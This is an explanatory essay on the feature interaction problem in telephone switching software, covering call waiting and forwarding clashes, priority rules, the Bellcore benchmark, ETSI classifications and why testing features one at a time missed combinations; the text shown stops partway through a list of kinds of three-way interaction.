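# The telephone feature interaction problem and what it implies for auditing AI systems built from many components

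## What is a telephone feature, and how did features that worked alone come to clash?

In software engineering, the feature interaction problem is that functions which work correctly alone can block, distort or disable one another when they run in the same system. Engineers first identified the problem in telephony, according to *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* (Turner and Magill, 2013). From the 1960s on, telephone companies sold optional features such as call forwarding and call waiting. Developers usually wrote and tested each feature separately, but a customer could have several on one line.

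The problem still attracts interest now that the old telephone network is gone, because the same pattern occurs in other systems. Developers divide a system into components, build and test each one separately, and find unexpected behaviour only when they combine them. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes this pattern in systems built from several machine-learning models. It takes its standard example from the telephone, where call forwarding and call waiting conflict when a line is busy.

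### The basic call and the computer that runs it

Telephone engineers call telephone service with no extras "plain old telephone service". It provides only the basic call, in which someone dials, a phone rings, someone answers, the two talk, and they hang up. A machine called a switch connects them from a telephone company building where the neighbourhood's lines meet.

For each call, the switch follows one sequence of steps for the caller's side and another for the called side. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, draw both as state machines, diagrams of the conditions, or states, a call can be in and the events that move it between them. On the caller's side, the switch collects the digits, analyses them, selects a route and sends the call on. On the called side, it checks that the line may receive the call, looks for a free line (the state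 "hunting facility"), presents the call and rings the phone. If the line is already in use, the called side moves from "hunting facility" to "exception", and on a plain telephone the caller hears the busy tone. Several features take effect at this transition.

Older switches did all this with electromechanical relays, so a new function meant new hardware. In the 1960s manufacturers began to replace the relay logic with a stored program, which turned the exchange into a computer and its services into software. According to *Just IN*, a history of telephone service software, this change made new services much easier to introduce (Redmond and Wade, 2001). AT&T's first such commercial switch was the No. 1 Electronic Switching System, which engineers had to test as "a machine for executing programs" before they could try even the simplest call on it (Bell Laboratories Record, 1965). It opened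 in Succasunna, New Jersey, on 30 May 1965. At the ceremony, the governor of New Jersey used three-way calling to add the US Secretary of Commerce to a call with a local mayor, according to a company history by McSorley and Freeman. By 1974 AT&T had 475 of these offices, serving almost six million lines.

### Features, subscribers and the meaning of "+"

The extras soon had a brand name, "Custom Calling Services". *1A Voice Storage System* (1982), a Bell System article, lists call waiting, call forwarding, three-way calling and speed calling among them, and ranks call waiting as the most popular. A customer who signs up for one of these services is a subscriber. Audestad, in *An introduction to Intelligent Networks*, uses "subscriber" only for whoever holds the contract and "user" for anyone who accesses the network. The distinction has some practical importance because a feature that one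 person pays for can change a call for someone who has bought nothing.

Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, gave the definition of a feature that fits most of this history. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines it as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. A system that developers describe by its features then has the form

B + F1 + F2 + F3 ...

where B is the base (here the basic call), each F is a feature, and "+" is composition, the operation that combines them. The plus sign looks more innocent than it is. It stands for whatever rule the designers chose for combining parts, and Zave warns that some composition rules are not associative, which means that the grouping of the parts can change the result. Two companies could take the same base and the same features and end up with telephones that behave differently.

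Braithwaite and Atlee distinguish a feature from a service by whether it can operate by itself. Plain telephone service can, so it is a service, while call waiting is a feature because it needs a basic call to add to. All telephone features therefore modify the same small base, and Zave gives this as the reason interactions are especially common in telephony.

Zave defines a feature interaction as some way in which one or more features modify or influence another in defining the behaviour of the whole system. Braithwaite and Atlee define it more briefly as one feature affecting the behaviour of another. Neither definition requires that anything go wrong, and some interactions are wanted. Authors have disagreed more about how broadly to define "feature". Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, includes nearly any change to the system, even an increase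 in the number of trunks a switch can handle. For the telephone cases, it is enough to use the narrower definition of a feature as an optional unit of behaviour added to the basic call.

### One call, two correct features

A hypothetical subscriber, Nancy, has two features on her line. Call waiting lets her take a second call while she is already talking. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) explains that the new caller hears ringing instead of the busy tone, and the subscriber hears a short tone in the middle of her conversation. She can then press the switch-hook briefly, called a "flash", to put the first caller on hold and talk to the second. Nancy's other feature, call forwarding on busy, sends any call that arrives while her line is in use to a number she has chosen, such as her office.

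1. Greg calls Nancy. Her line is free, her phone rings and she answers. Both features stay idle, because both depend on the line being busy.
2. While they talk, John dials Nancy's number. The switch starts a new called-side sequence for John's call, alongside the one that is already running for Greg's.
3. The switch looks for a free line and finds Nancy's in use. John's call is about to pass from "hunting facility" to "exception".
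4. The condition for call waiting now holds. Under that feature's specification the switch should let John hear ringing, play the tone to Nancy and keep the call at her line.
5. The condition for call forwarding on busy holds too, on the strength of the same fact. Under that specification the switch should send John's call to the office.
6. There is only one call from John. It cannot wait at Nancy's line and also leave for the office.

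Whichever action the switch takes, it violates the description of the other feature. *Feature interaction*, a review of the field by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), uses this pair as its opening example and concludes that the subscriber's expectations fail either way. Yet no component has malfunctioned. Call waiting and call forwarding would each work every time if an engineer tested them on separate lines. The system lacks a rule for which feature prevails, and neither specification had reason to include one because neither mentions the other feature.

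### Features as condition-action rules

The numbered steps are already much like rules, in which the switch takes an action if a condition holds. Zave makes this explicit for the features she calls "busy treatments", which include forwarding the call, interrupting the person called, retrying later and offering voice mail. She supposes a language in which a developer specifies each treatment by an enabling condition, an action and a priority. When several treatments are enabled at once, a special composition rule ensures that the switch applies only the one with the highest priority.

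Suppose busy treatment B1 has the condition E1, busy treatment B2 has the condition E2, and B2 has the higher priority. On its own, B1 acts whenever E1 is true. In the combined system, it acts only when E1 is true and E2 is false, even though nobody has edited B1. Zave regards this change as intentional and desirable because it lets developers add a new busy treatment without rewriting the old ones.

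What happens to a call to Nancy's telephone can depend heavily on the priorities. Suppose call waiting can handle one extra call at a time, so its condition is "the line is busy and no call is already waiting". The condition for forwarding is "the line is busy".

- With call waiting on top, forwarding acts when the line is busy and a call is already waiting. John's call waits at Nancy's line, and a further caller reaches the office. Both features do something useful.
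- With forwarding on top, call waiting acts when the line is busy, no call is waiting, and the line is *not* busy. That can never happen. Nancy pays for a feature that will not operate once, and no error message will tell her so.

Telephone software still settles the clash this way. Alianza's *Feature cheat sheet*, part of a manual for mobile-network software, requires forwarding on busy to run after call waiting, which may itself return a busy response. The business telephone provider 8x8 leaves the choice to its customers, who must turn off forwarding on busy if they want to receive a second call. *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony* (Lennox and Schulzrinne, 2000) suggests no longer offering the two features separately and instead letting users program what should happen when the phone is busy. All of these approaches can work, but someone has to know about the clash before choosing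 one.

Braithwaite and Atlee start with a more detailed description of features and reach a similar picture. They specify each feature as a table. Each row covers one event that arrives while the feature is in one particular state. It lists the state that follows, any events the feature sends out in response and any assertions it makes, such as a claim that it is now using some piece of equipment. Formally, the table is a partial function, because most combinations of state and input have no row. The feature does nothing in those cases.

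They then stack the active features on top of the basic call in order of priority. A signal enters at the top and travels down. Each feature may pass it on unchanged, consume it and act, or consume it and send something different to the layer below. Call waiting works by consuming the notice that the basic call is about to move from "hunting facility" to "exception". A feature lower in the stack that needed the same notice would not receive it in its original form. A feature's position in the stack therefore sets its priority, as a number does in Zave's version.

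The same kind of clash can occur in any system where two rules can apply at once, their actions cannot both take place, and the rules have either no order or an order that somebody set without this case in mind. Many rule systems meet that description. Clashes are more frequent in telephony because it has so few signals. Griffeth points out that the same flash can mean "give me a dial tone", "add this person to the call", "switch to the other caller" or "drop the last person", depending on which feature is active. Systems with more signals may avoid that confusion, but the clash on Nancy's line would remain because it involves no ambiguous signal.

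### When engineers recognised the problem

Most of the well-known papers on feature interaction date from the 1990s, but the problem was recognized earlier. Zave's web page *About Feature Interaction* dates its recognition as an important problem in telecommunications to the early 1980s. Zave, an industry insider, gives this date in a single sentence and cites no document for it. Bredereke places the start of awareness at the end of the 1980s. The two dates may describe different groups, with developers inside telephone companies aware of the problem some years before anyone wrote about it for outsiders.

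The problem is reliably documented in print from the late 1980s. Redmond and Wade cite a December 1988 article by Seth Homayoon and Harmi Singh on how new network services interact with those already built into switches. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), from Bell Labs, calls deciding how a new feature should interact with existing ones "a significant task". The problem had its name by July 1989, when T. F. Bowen and five colleagues presented a four-page paper titled "The Feature Interaction Problem in Telecommunications Systems" at a conference in London. Keck and Kuehn list the paper first among the references of their 1998 survey.

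Feature interaction became an organised research field in the 1990s. The FORCES Project's *Telecommunications Service Bibliography* records the first international workshop on the subject, held in Florida in December 1992. Two magazines of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, *Communications* and *Computer*, devoted issues to it in August 1993. By 2002 there had been six workshops. Bredereke reports that industry and universities worked on the problem together at these meetings, and Calder and colleagues credit the series with stimulating much of the research in the area.

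### Why the intelligent network made it urgent

Features had been clashing for years before the burst of activity around 1990, which is largely explained by a change in who wrote them. In the early decades, switch manufacturers also wrote the software for their switches. A manufacturer adding a feature could go through the existing ones and decide how the new one should behave with each. The Bell Labs article of 1989 gives the example of automatic callback, which completes a call once a busy line becomes free. It cannot start if the busy person has call waiting, because the new call could simply wait, but it can start if somebody is already waiting.

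Comparing features was slow, and there were many pairs to compare. Griffeth, of Bellcore, the research company of the regional American telephone companies, examined eight common features, including call waiting and call forwarding on busy. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had specified interactions, and some had more than one, for a total of 37. Switches by then carried hundreds of features. Still, as long as one manufacturer held the descriptions of every feature on its switch, it could at least attempt the comparison.

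The telephone companies disliked the arrangement because they depended on the manufacturers for every new service and sometimes competed with them. Redmond and Wade give the example of Centrex, a service through which a telephone company ran a customer's internal office lines from its own switch. The manufacturers who had to implement Centrex also sold equipment that customers could install in their offices instead. As competition entered the telephone market, the telephone companies also wanted to launch new services quickly and buy equipment from the cheapest supplier.

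Their answer was the intelligent network, a design that several regional companies and Bellcore began to develop in the mid-1980s. It moved the logic of new services out of the switch and into separate computers, and it defined points in the basic call where an outside program could intervene. When a call reaches one of these points and the right condition holds, the switch suspends the call and queries a computer known as a service control point. That computer decides what should happen and typically returns instructions, and the switch then resumes the call. A first version appeared in 1985. A more ambitious one followed in late 1986, but the industry soon judged it too risky to build in full. Standards for an "Advanced Intelligent Network" followed in 1990, and the ITU issued an international recommendation, *Principles of intelligent network architecture*, in October 1992.

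The design made features easier to add but harder to reconcile. Different suppliers could now write features for the same basic call, and Braithwaite and Atlee observe that these outside developers were unlikely to know the base system or the existing features well. Bredereke adds that the architecture required each service to attach directly to the basic call, so none could build on another. Developers could therefore work independently, but a service that depended on the notion of "the person called" could not account for another service that changed who that person was. The standard reserved a place in the switch for a "feature interaction manager" but left implementers to work out how it should handle interactions.

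Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, called feature interaction a major roadblock to the network's central purpose, the rapid introduction of features in a market with many suppliers. They also assembled example interactions against which researchers could measure their methods. Griffeth and Lin (1993), in *Extending telecommunications systems*, wrote that many features are simple and that finding the interactions between a particular pair can be easy, but that the problem becomes hard when many new features must be added quickly. Redmond and Wade (2001) named interactions between services and restrictive technical standards as two of the reasons why the tools that let telephone companies create their own services had only limited success. Their example of an interaction in the new network was the one between call forwarding and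 call waiting.

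## What kinds of interactions occurred, and which of them were faults?

The conflict between call waiting and call forwarding on busy is easy to see because one person has both features on the same line. Many of the interactions that engineers catalogued in the 1990s were harder to see because they involved two or three people, each with a different feature, or equipment in different places.

### The Bellcore benchmark

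Cameron and colleagues assembled the Bellcore benchmark, a set of example interactions, in 1993, partly to show how wide the problem was. Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, worked through the 1994 version, which has 22 numbered examples. One example contains two interactions, so there are 23 interactions in total.

Cameron and colleagues classified the examples in two ways, one of which was by the number of users and network components involved. Five examples involve one user and one component, three involve one user and several components, and ten involve more than one user. In the last four, a customer's feature interacts with a function of the telephone system itself, such as billing.

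They also classified the examples by cause, reasoning that problems with the same cause may have the same solution. Bredereke's *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?* lists their causes under three headings. The table rewords these more plainly and adds an example of each.

| Cause | What it includes | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Violated assumptions | What a feature takes for granted about names and numbers, available data, who runs which part of the network, control of the call, or signals | Automatic callback needs a busy signal, which call waiting suppresses |
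| Limited network support | Telephones that can send only a few signals, and network components that can tell each other very little | The "#" button means one thing to a calling card service and another to voice mail |
| Problems of distributed systems | Competition for resources, personal copies of a feature with their own settings, timing, features spread over several machines, operations that other events can interrupt | Call waiting and three-way calling need the same piece of equipment |

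The "#" case shows that the headings overlap. A calling card lets a customer charge calls to an account from any telephone by entering a long card number and a PIN. She can then press "#" to start another call without entering them again. Many voice mail systems also use "#" to mark the end of a mailbox number or password, so a customer who calls her voice mail with the card may cut herself off when she logs in. The clash can be attributed to the telephone having only twelve buttons, or to each service's definition assuming that no other service is using them. Bredereke puts more weight on the assumption. The choice affects the remedy, because an extra signal would settle only this clash, while a rule about which service may use which button would prevent others like it.

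Some interactions come from a safeguard. Call screening, which stops calls to numbers on a list, has to look up that list in a database. A national pizza chain may use a feature that looks up the branch nearest to the caller. Bredereke points out that a switch may allow only one lookup per call, to prevent endless loops. A household with call screening then cannot call the chain to order a pizza, because the call needs two lookups.

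Researchers always had more than one way to classify such cases. Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, surveyed several classifications within months of the benchmark's publication.

### What one feature can do to another

Au and Atlee grouped the benchmark's interactions by effect, because the cause of an interaction explains how designers missed it but doesn't specify what a computer program should check for. One feature may change what another does next, alter the data it receives, take equipment it needs, or prevent parts of the call process from ever running. Au and Atlee added a group for broken assumptions, such as a screening feature's assumption that nobody can reach a barred number by calling another number that forwards to it.

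One kind of interaction is a change of control. For example, Greg has automatic callback, which watches a busy line and rings him when it becomes free. He calls Nancy, who has call waiting and is talking to John. Call waiting stops Nancy's basic call from moving to "exception", which would have sent Greg a busy signal. He hears ringing instead, and because no busy signal reaches his side of the call, he cannot activate automatic callback. Au and Atlee count the blocked step in Nancy's basic call as one interaction and the resulting loss of automatic callback on Greg's line as another.

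This is not clearly a fault, because the 1989 Bell Labs article presented the same outcome as a deliberate rule. The rule works well if Nancy takes the waiting call, but if she ignores the tone, Greg hears ringing and cannot ask for a callback.

In some interactions, one feature **changes data** that another feature uses. Calling number delivery shows Nancy her callers' numbers, and number delivery blocking lets Greg withhold his. When he calls her, the blocking feature alters the number in the call request, so her side never receives the real one. Bredereke describes this as a conflict of goals, which a designer can resolve only by weakening one of the features. One option is to display 1-111-1111-1111 for every unlisted number.

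Some features interact because they need the same limited equipment. A bridge is the equipment that lets one line handle a second call. Three-way calling needs a bridge to place the second call, and call waiting needs one to receive it, but the switch allocates only one to each line. If Nancy is talking to Greg and accepts John's call through call waiting, she cannot then use three-way calling. Allocating more bridges to each line would fix this interaction, but extra equipment would not fix the conflict over Greg's number.

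**An endless loop.** A feature can also interact with another copy of itself. Suppose Nancy forwards her calls to Greg, and Greg forwards his to Nancy. A call to either of them goes back and forth and never reaches many of its normal states. Few people would set this up on purpose, but Zave describes how a similar loop can arise by accident. An office worker, Alice, signs up for a mobility service that sends her calls to wherever she is, and her office number forwards every call to the service. Whenever the service's data places her in her office, the service sends the call to her office number, which forwards it back.

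### The harms

The clearest loss of privacy among Zave's examples involves email. Alice writes to someone she knows only as anon@remailer. The remailer, a service that hides its users' addresses, forwards her message to Bob@host2. Bob is on holiday and has set up an automatic reply. His mail system receives a message from Alice addressed to Bob@host2, so it replies to her from that address, which reveals who her correspondent is.

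Both features worked as designed. The remailer delivered the message without revealing Bob's address, and the automatic reply notified a correspondent that he was away. The designer of the reply feature had assumed that a message's final address is the one its sender used, but the remailer is designed to forward messages to a different address.

ETSI's *Intelligent Network (IN); Service and service feature interaction* (1995), a report by the European standards body for telecommunications, describes a user who has one feature that rejects calls from people on his blacklist and another that returns the most recent incoming call. He misses a call from a friend, and then the screening feature rejects a call from someone on the blacklist. If the designers worked independently, the return feature may have stored the rejected caller's number as the latest one. In that case, when the user tries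 to call his friend back, he reaches the person he had blocked.

Many other examples concern calls that get through when they should not, or fail to reach the right person:

- Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on "do not disturb". Her phone rings anyway, because the feature does not apply to forwarded calls.
- A blocking feature lets an unwelcome caller hear ringing without ringing any phone. Voice mail treats this as an unanswered call and invites the caller to leave a message.
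- Bob's forwarding feature replaces the caller's number with his own. Carol has blocked Alice, but Alice's forwarded call appears to come from Bob and gets through. If Carol misses such a call and tries to return it, her call goes to Bob's number, which forwards it to Carol.
- An Internet telephone server rings several of a person's devices at once and connects the first to answer. One of them forwards its calls to voice mail. The machine answers before the person can, and the server cancels the other attempts.

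Zave describes the cases involving Carol and the blocked caller, and Lennox and Schulzrinne describe the one with several devices. All of them waste somebody's time, and the blocking failures could cause more serious harm if the caller is a threat.

Feature interactions are more serious when they affect emergency calls. The benchmark includes an interaction between three-way calling and 911, the American emergency number. Au and Atlee classify it as a change of control on the caller's line. Lennox and Schulzrinne explain that in the traditional network, the caller's telephone usually could not end a 911 call, and the line stayed open until the emergency operator hung up. They warned in 2000 that Internet telephones control their own calls, so the network cannot enforce this rule unless the telephone cooperates. ETSI suggested an "Exclusive Emergency" category for services that no other service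 may affect, which would let emergency calls bypass screening and other restrictions. These are warnings and precautions, not reports of emergency calls that went wrong.

People who worked on telephone software also stressed that interactions made development slower and more expensive. Zave calls interactions a notorious source of software bugs and of cost and schedule overruns. Atlee (2011), in *Feature Interactions*, goes further and says that finding, analysing and resolving them "dominates the feature-development process". Neither gives a figure in money or hours, but an ETSI exercise illustrates the work involved. Its analysts examined a single pair of features, unconditional call forwarding and incoming call screening. Forwarding involves a caller, a called person and somebody who receives the forwarded call. Screening involves a screener and a person screened. The analysts assigned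 these roles in every possible way and got 36 cases to check.

They marked 24 of the 36 as having no impact. The other 12 included one that ETSI thought a search by rules of thumb would probably miss. In that interaction, A has blacklisted C, so a direct call between them would fail. But if A calls B, who has forwarded his calls to C, the network connects A to C. By Atlee's count, a telephone system can have more than 1,000 features, and one commercial switch, the DMS-100, had 35 types of call forwarding.

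### Recorded incidents and constructed examples

Analysts constructed nearly all of these telephone cases by working out, from descriptions of features, what would happen if somebody combined them. Cameron and colleagues presented theirs as prototypical examples, while Zave and ETSI use stock names or letters in place of customers. The features were real, however. Au and Atlee relied on the DMS-100 documentation and their knowledge of their own university's telephones for their study of the benchmark. The examples are therefore good evidence that such interactions could occur, but they cannot show how often customers ran into them or how much harm followed.

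The evidence for the "#" clash is stronger, because a telephone company changed a product to deal with it. Bredereke once subscribed to a calling card service in which the customer had to hold the "#" button for at least two seconds to start a new call. There is still no count of the customers who lost calls before the change.

Commercial secrecy may explain some of the silence. Calder and colleagues found the industry reluctant to discuss how it handled interactions, and companies had even less reason to publicize their failures. The low stakes of an ordinary call probably contributed too. Calder and colleagues remark that cutting one off might at most annoy the people on it, and few people would report that to anyone who kept records.

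Interactions in cars are better documented, because the US road-safety regulator publishes information on defects. Atlee took several examples from these records. The 2010 Toyota Prius had one braking system that recovered energy from the car's motion and another that kept the wheels from locking. On rough or slippery roads, their interaction reduced the braking force after the anti-lock system acted, so the car took longer to stop. The regulator's records list 62 reported crashes and 12 injuries. In the 2003 Toyota Sequoia, a miscalculated steering angle could set off the stability control at low speed. The car then braked without showing its brake lights, which led to several near misses but no reported crashes.

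These incidents show that interactions between features can injure people, but they are weaker evidence about components that all work as specified. Atlee classifies both as "good interactions gone bad", in which designers intended the features to work together but made errors in a complex controller or let an error spread from one feature to another. On the Sequoia, a component's value for the steering angle was wrong, whereas nothing on Nancy's line was wrong in that sense.

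### Technical and policy interactions

If every feature can meet its specification while the customer is still unhappy, the specifications alone are not enough to determine what counts as a fault. ETSI dealt with this partly by calling any mutual influence between services "interworking" and reserving "interaction" for the undesired cases. A freephone service, for example, is meant to change who pays for a call, so ETSI treats its effect on basic telephone service as desired interworking. That effect is an interaction under the broader definitions of Zave and of Braithwaite and Atlee.

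ETSI then divides undesired interactions into technical and policy interactions. In a technical interaction, one of the services fails to meet its basic technical requirements, either at once or soon afterwards. In a policy interaction, every service meets those requirements, but somebody finds the result unacceptable. The customer may object on economic, social or ergonomic grounds, or the service provider or network operator may object for business reasons.

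The shortage of bridges is a technical interaction by this test, because three-way calling does not work when the customer asks for it. The automatic email reply would be a policy interaction, since both features did what their designers intended. The withheld number is harder to classify. Number delivery has failed if its requirement is "show the caller's number", but it has succeeded if the requirement is "show the caller's number unless the caller withholds it", even though Nancy's display is the same in both cases. An engineer can therefore change how ETSI's test classifies an interaction by rewording a requirement.

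Lennox and Schulzrinne divide interactions by whether the people involved want the same thing. In a cooperative interaction they do, and all of them would avoid the clash if they could. For example, a call might go to voice mail while its recipient is reaching for another phone, which almost anyone would call a fault. In an adversarial interaction, people disagree about what should happen to the call, and one of them is trying to get around another's feature. When Greg pays to withhold his number and Nancy wants to see it, the result can be a fault only from Nancy's point of view.

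According to Zave, an interaction is always bad if it makes the system's description inconsistent or violates a well-established principle that the whole system should obey. But telephony has very few such principles. Atlee quotes Zave's 2001 remark that she could not think of a single interesting statement that would hold for a system with all the features of the public network. In other cases, Zave considers the boundary between good and bad interactions often subjective.

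### When the right outcome depends on the reason

ETSI gives an example in which the same settings call for opposite results depending on where the user is, which the switch cannot detect. A user has ordered a wake-up call for 5.30 every working day. One evening he forwards his calls to a friend's house, and the next morning the wake-up call is due. It should ring at his own house if he has gone home and forgotten to cancel the forwarding, but at his friend's if he is still there.

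Zave's example of chained call forwarding raises the same difficulty with three people. Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. When somebody calls Alice, should the call stop at Bob's telephone or continue to Carol's?

Suppose Alice is on holiday and has forwarded her calls to Bob, her secretary. Bob is working at Carol's desk today, so he has forwarded his calls there. A call to Alice should continue to Carol's telephone, where Bob will answer it on Alice's behalf. Now suppose Bob is on holiday and has forwarded his calls to Carol, his secretary. Alice is borrowing Bob's office, so she has forwarded her calls to his telephone. A call to Alice should stop at Bob's telephone. If it continues to Carol, it reaches a secretary who does not work for Alice, and the telephone beside Alice does not ring.

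Zave (1995), in *Secrets of Call Forwarding*, explains the difference by separating two purposes that ordinary call forwarding combines. In "follow me" forwarding, the subscriber expects to answer her own calls somewhere else, so the new number stands for a telephone. In "delegate" forwarding, she wants someone else to answer them, so the number stands for a person. Bob's own forwarding should apply to Alice's calls if she has delegated them to him, but not if she is using his telephone to answer them herself.

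The distinction also clarifies "do not disturb", which can mean that nobody should ring this telephone or that nobody should call this person. Under the second meaning, a house-sitter who forwards her calls to the house would still receive them even though the owner, who is on holiday, has blocked his own. Zave replaces the three standard forwarding features with five single-purpose ones. There is no "follow me" version of forwarding on busy, because a person whose telephone is busy is normally at home using it.

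Zave and ETSI disagree about how much to ask of subscribers. ETSI would allow a provider to leave some choices to them, and suggests recording the answer to the wake-up question in the subscriber's profile. Zave thinks it unreasonable to expect subscribers to answer questions about feature interactions that experts have been unable to resolve. Her own method also needs information from subscribers, but it is easier for them to provide. Alice has to know whether she will be answering her own calls, but not how two features combine.

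This method should work for many cases of forwarding, but no classification of features can correct a setting that the user no longer intends. With a "follow me" label, the wake-up call would go to the friend's house. That is right while the man is there minding the cat, but wrong if he has gone home and forgotten about the forwarding.

### Interactions that people want

Some interactions are useful enough that a telephone company would want to preserve them. Zave gives the example of a physician who has a special number for medical calls. When he calls a patient from home, an identification feature displays this number instead of his home number. The patient recognises the caller, and the physician keeps his home number private. If the patient returns the call after the physician has left home, the call goes to the special number, so another feature, "find me", can locate him wherever he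 is.

The identification feature helps "find me" by replacing the caller's number. Bob's forwarding feature made the same kind of substitution, which let Alice get past Carol's blocking. A program that looked only for altered numbers would report both. Someone has to know what the people on the call are trying to do in order to tell the two cases apart.

Zave objects that most of the literature nevertheless assumes that all feature interactions are bad. The assumption comes partly from how the term is used. ETSI's definition includes it, and Au and Atlee observe that most software developers use the term for unintended interactions between features that they had thought unrelated. The assumption also reflects how the field began. The telephone companies that encouraged the research wanted to remove an obstacle to selling new features, so they had no reason to ask researchers about interactions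 that improved a service.

A more practical reason is that a program can check whether two features still meet their separate specifications once combined. Many of the formal methods that Calder and colleagues review define an interaction as a failure of this check. The check doesn't require information about Alice's holiday plans, but it would also flag Zave's busy treatments, even though they override one another by design.

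Treating every interaction as a fault does little damage while engineers are still searching for interactions. A false alarm wastes some of their time, but a missed interaction could do much more harm. Calder and colleagues accept that particular interactions may be harmless but maintain that, in general, interactions can severely damage both system development and user expectations. Zave's objection is stronger once engineers start removing the interactions they have found, because an engineer who treated every alarm as a fault would disable the physician's returned calls along with Bob's accidental unmasking. For this reason, Au and Atlee say a detection method should both confirm that the specified interactions behave as intended and find the unspecified ones.

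## Why did testing each feature not reveal the interactions?

In Zave's notation, a test of call waiting runs on B + F1 and a test of call forwarding on busy runs on B + F2, but the clash on Nancy's line occurs only in B + F1 + F2. To find it, engineers had to examine the features together, and the number of possible combinations was enormous.

### Counting the combinations

A set of n features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each feature can be paired with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. It contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. The total number of combinations of two or more features is 2ⁿ − n − 1, as Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues note in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (2013).

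| Features | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 247 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

The first row matches the size of Griffeth's comparison, and the last roughly matches that of a whole telephone system. The testing work also grows with every feature added. When a company with 100 features adds another, it creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples.

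Engineers could not safely infer that two features would work together from the pairs they had already checked. In an example from ETSI, an alternative billing service works with call forwarding, and call forwarding works with a feature that makes callers enter a key code. But the billing service may fail with the key-code feature because it cannot recognise the recorded prompt for the code.

One test can cover many of the combinations counted in the table. For example, a telephone with 100 features switched on contains all 4,950 pairs of features at once. But most pairs interact only during particular calls, so a tester also has to place the right call between the right people.

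### How many cases one pair can hide

ETSI found 36 cases for call forwarding and call screening in a single arrangement, in which B forwards his calls to C. Any of the three people, A, B and C, may screen calls from either of the others, which gives six possible screenings. Any of them may also call either of the others, which gives six possible calls, and so 6 × 6 = 36 cases. Since 24 of the cases had no impact, a tester who picked one at random would have had a two in three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

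Timing multiplies the work again. ETSI lists eight events in the life of a feature, such as activation, deactivation and a change to its settings. An analyst has to check what each event would do to the other feature in each of four states, from "subscribed" to "invoked", which makes 32 combinations. The analyst must then swap the two features and repeat the check, which brings the total to 64 per pair. Because of cases like the forwarding loop, the analyst must also check each feature against itself, which adds 32 combinations per feature. For 100 features, the total is 320,000, not counting variations in who is calling whom.

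The swap is necessary because the order can change the result. Automatic recall lets people return the last call they received. Suppose Bob forwards his calls to Carol. If Alice calls Bob, Carol's telephone rings, and Carol can use automatic recall to reach Alice. ETSI sees no problem with this. But if Bob calls Alice and she uses automatic recall, her call goes to Carol, who never called her and may not understand why Alice is calling.

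### Assumptions that were true during the test

More testing would have helped only if engineers had known which cases to try. Many interactions come from unwritten assumptions that hold on a test telephone with no other features. The assumption behind the "#" clash is one example, and Bredereke describes another, that a call has only two ends.

Bredereke's main example is a screening feature that lets parents block certain numbers on the family telephone. A teenager can get around it by setting the blocked number as the destination for call forwarding and then calling his own number. On a line without forwarding, the number dialled and the number reached are always the same, so the screening feature would pass every test. Calder and colleagues quote Hoover and Rochefort, who regarded this initial "accidental" correctness as a major cause of feature interactions.

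Reversing the order of the two features does not solve the problem. Suppose a customer has blocked long-distance calls from his line and then forwards his calls to the friend he is staying with in a neighbouring town. If screening checks the forwarded calls, it will block them all, and nobody will be able to reach him. Bredereke concludes that every feature that relies on "the person called" has to define that term as forwarding does. Someone who wrote a screening feature before forwarding existed could hardly have done so.

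### How adding a feature makes a true statement false

The following statement is true of the basic call:

*If Nancy's line is in use, anyone who calls her hears the busy tone.*

With basic telephone service, anyone who calls Nancy while she is on the phone hears a busy tone. That statement becomes false when she adds call waiting, because the next caller hears ringing, even though nobody has changed the basic call or described it incorrectly. A system is non-monotonic if adding a part can make a previously true statement about it false. Ordinary logic is monotonic, so a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. Calder and colleagues credit Hugo Velthuijsen with first describing the difficulty non-monotonicity causes for telephone features, and most formal methods needed special techniques to handle it.

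A developer could try to save the statement by adding an exception for lines that have call waiting and no call already waiting. Call forwarding on busy would make the new version false. To remain true, the statement would have to mention every feature that affects a busy line, including those that other companies have not written yet. A successful test therefore supports a conclusion only about the set of features present during the test. When a new feature is added, engineers have to repeat the test or find a reason why the feature could not affect the result.

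When a feature makes a statement about the basic call false, other features may still depend on that statement. In the basic call, a ringing telephone means that someone is calling. A feature that returns the last call makes sense only if the last ring came from a caller. But Griffeth lists two other reasons a telephone with features may ring: the user has hung up while another call is on hold, or a line the user was monitoring has become free. The first happened often in Griffeth's household. Someone would check the voice mail, press the switch-hook too briefly to hang up, and make another call. When that call ended, the telephone rang, and whoever answered it heard the voice mail menu.

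### Features that nobody could test together

Sometimes no single organisation had both of the features that interacted. ETSI observes that intelligent-network services had different designers and mostly ran on different networks. For instance, an office's private exchange may reroute calls that a service in the public network is also handling. ETSI considers such an interaction impossible to resolve unless engineers treat the two networks as one system.

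Competition made interactions harder to find. ETSI wanted a coordinating authority to help developers avoid conflicts, but it expected competing providers to treat their planned services as sensitive information. It also doubted that anyone could certify that a service had no unhandled interactions. Calder and colleagues add that in a market with many suppliers, nobody knows about every service in the network or can change other suppliers' services. Even within one company, the documentation for old systems was often missing. Engineers therefore could not list all the pairs of features they needed to test.

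### Is it enough to check pairs?

Engineers who did have all the descriptions could reduce their work greatly by checking only pairs. This is safe if every interaction among three or more features contains an interaction between two of them. ETSI distinguishes three ways in which services S1, S2 and S3 may interact:

- In a bilateral interaction, the pairs S1–S2, S2–S3 and S3–S1 interact independently.
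- In a multilateral interaction, the problem involves all three services together.
- In a roundabout interaction, the interaction between S1 and S2 causes another between one of them and S3.

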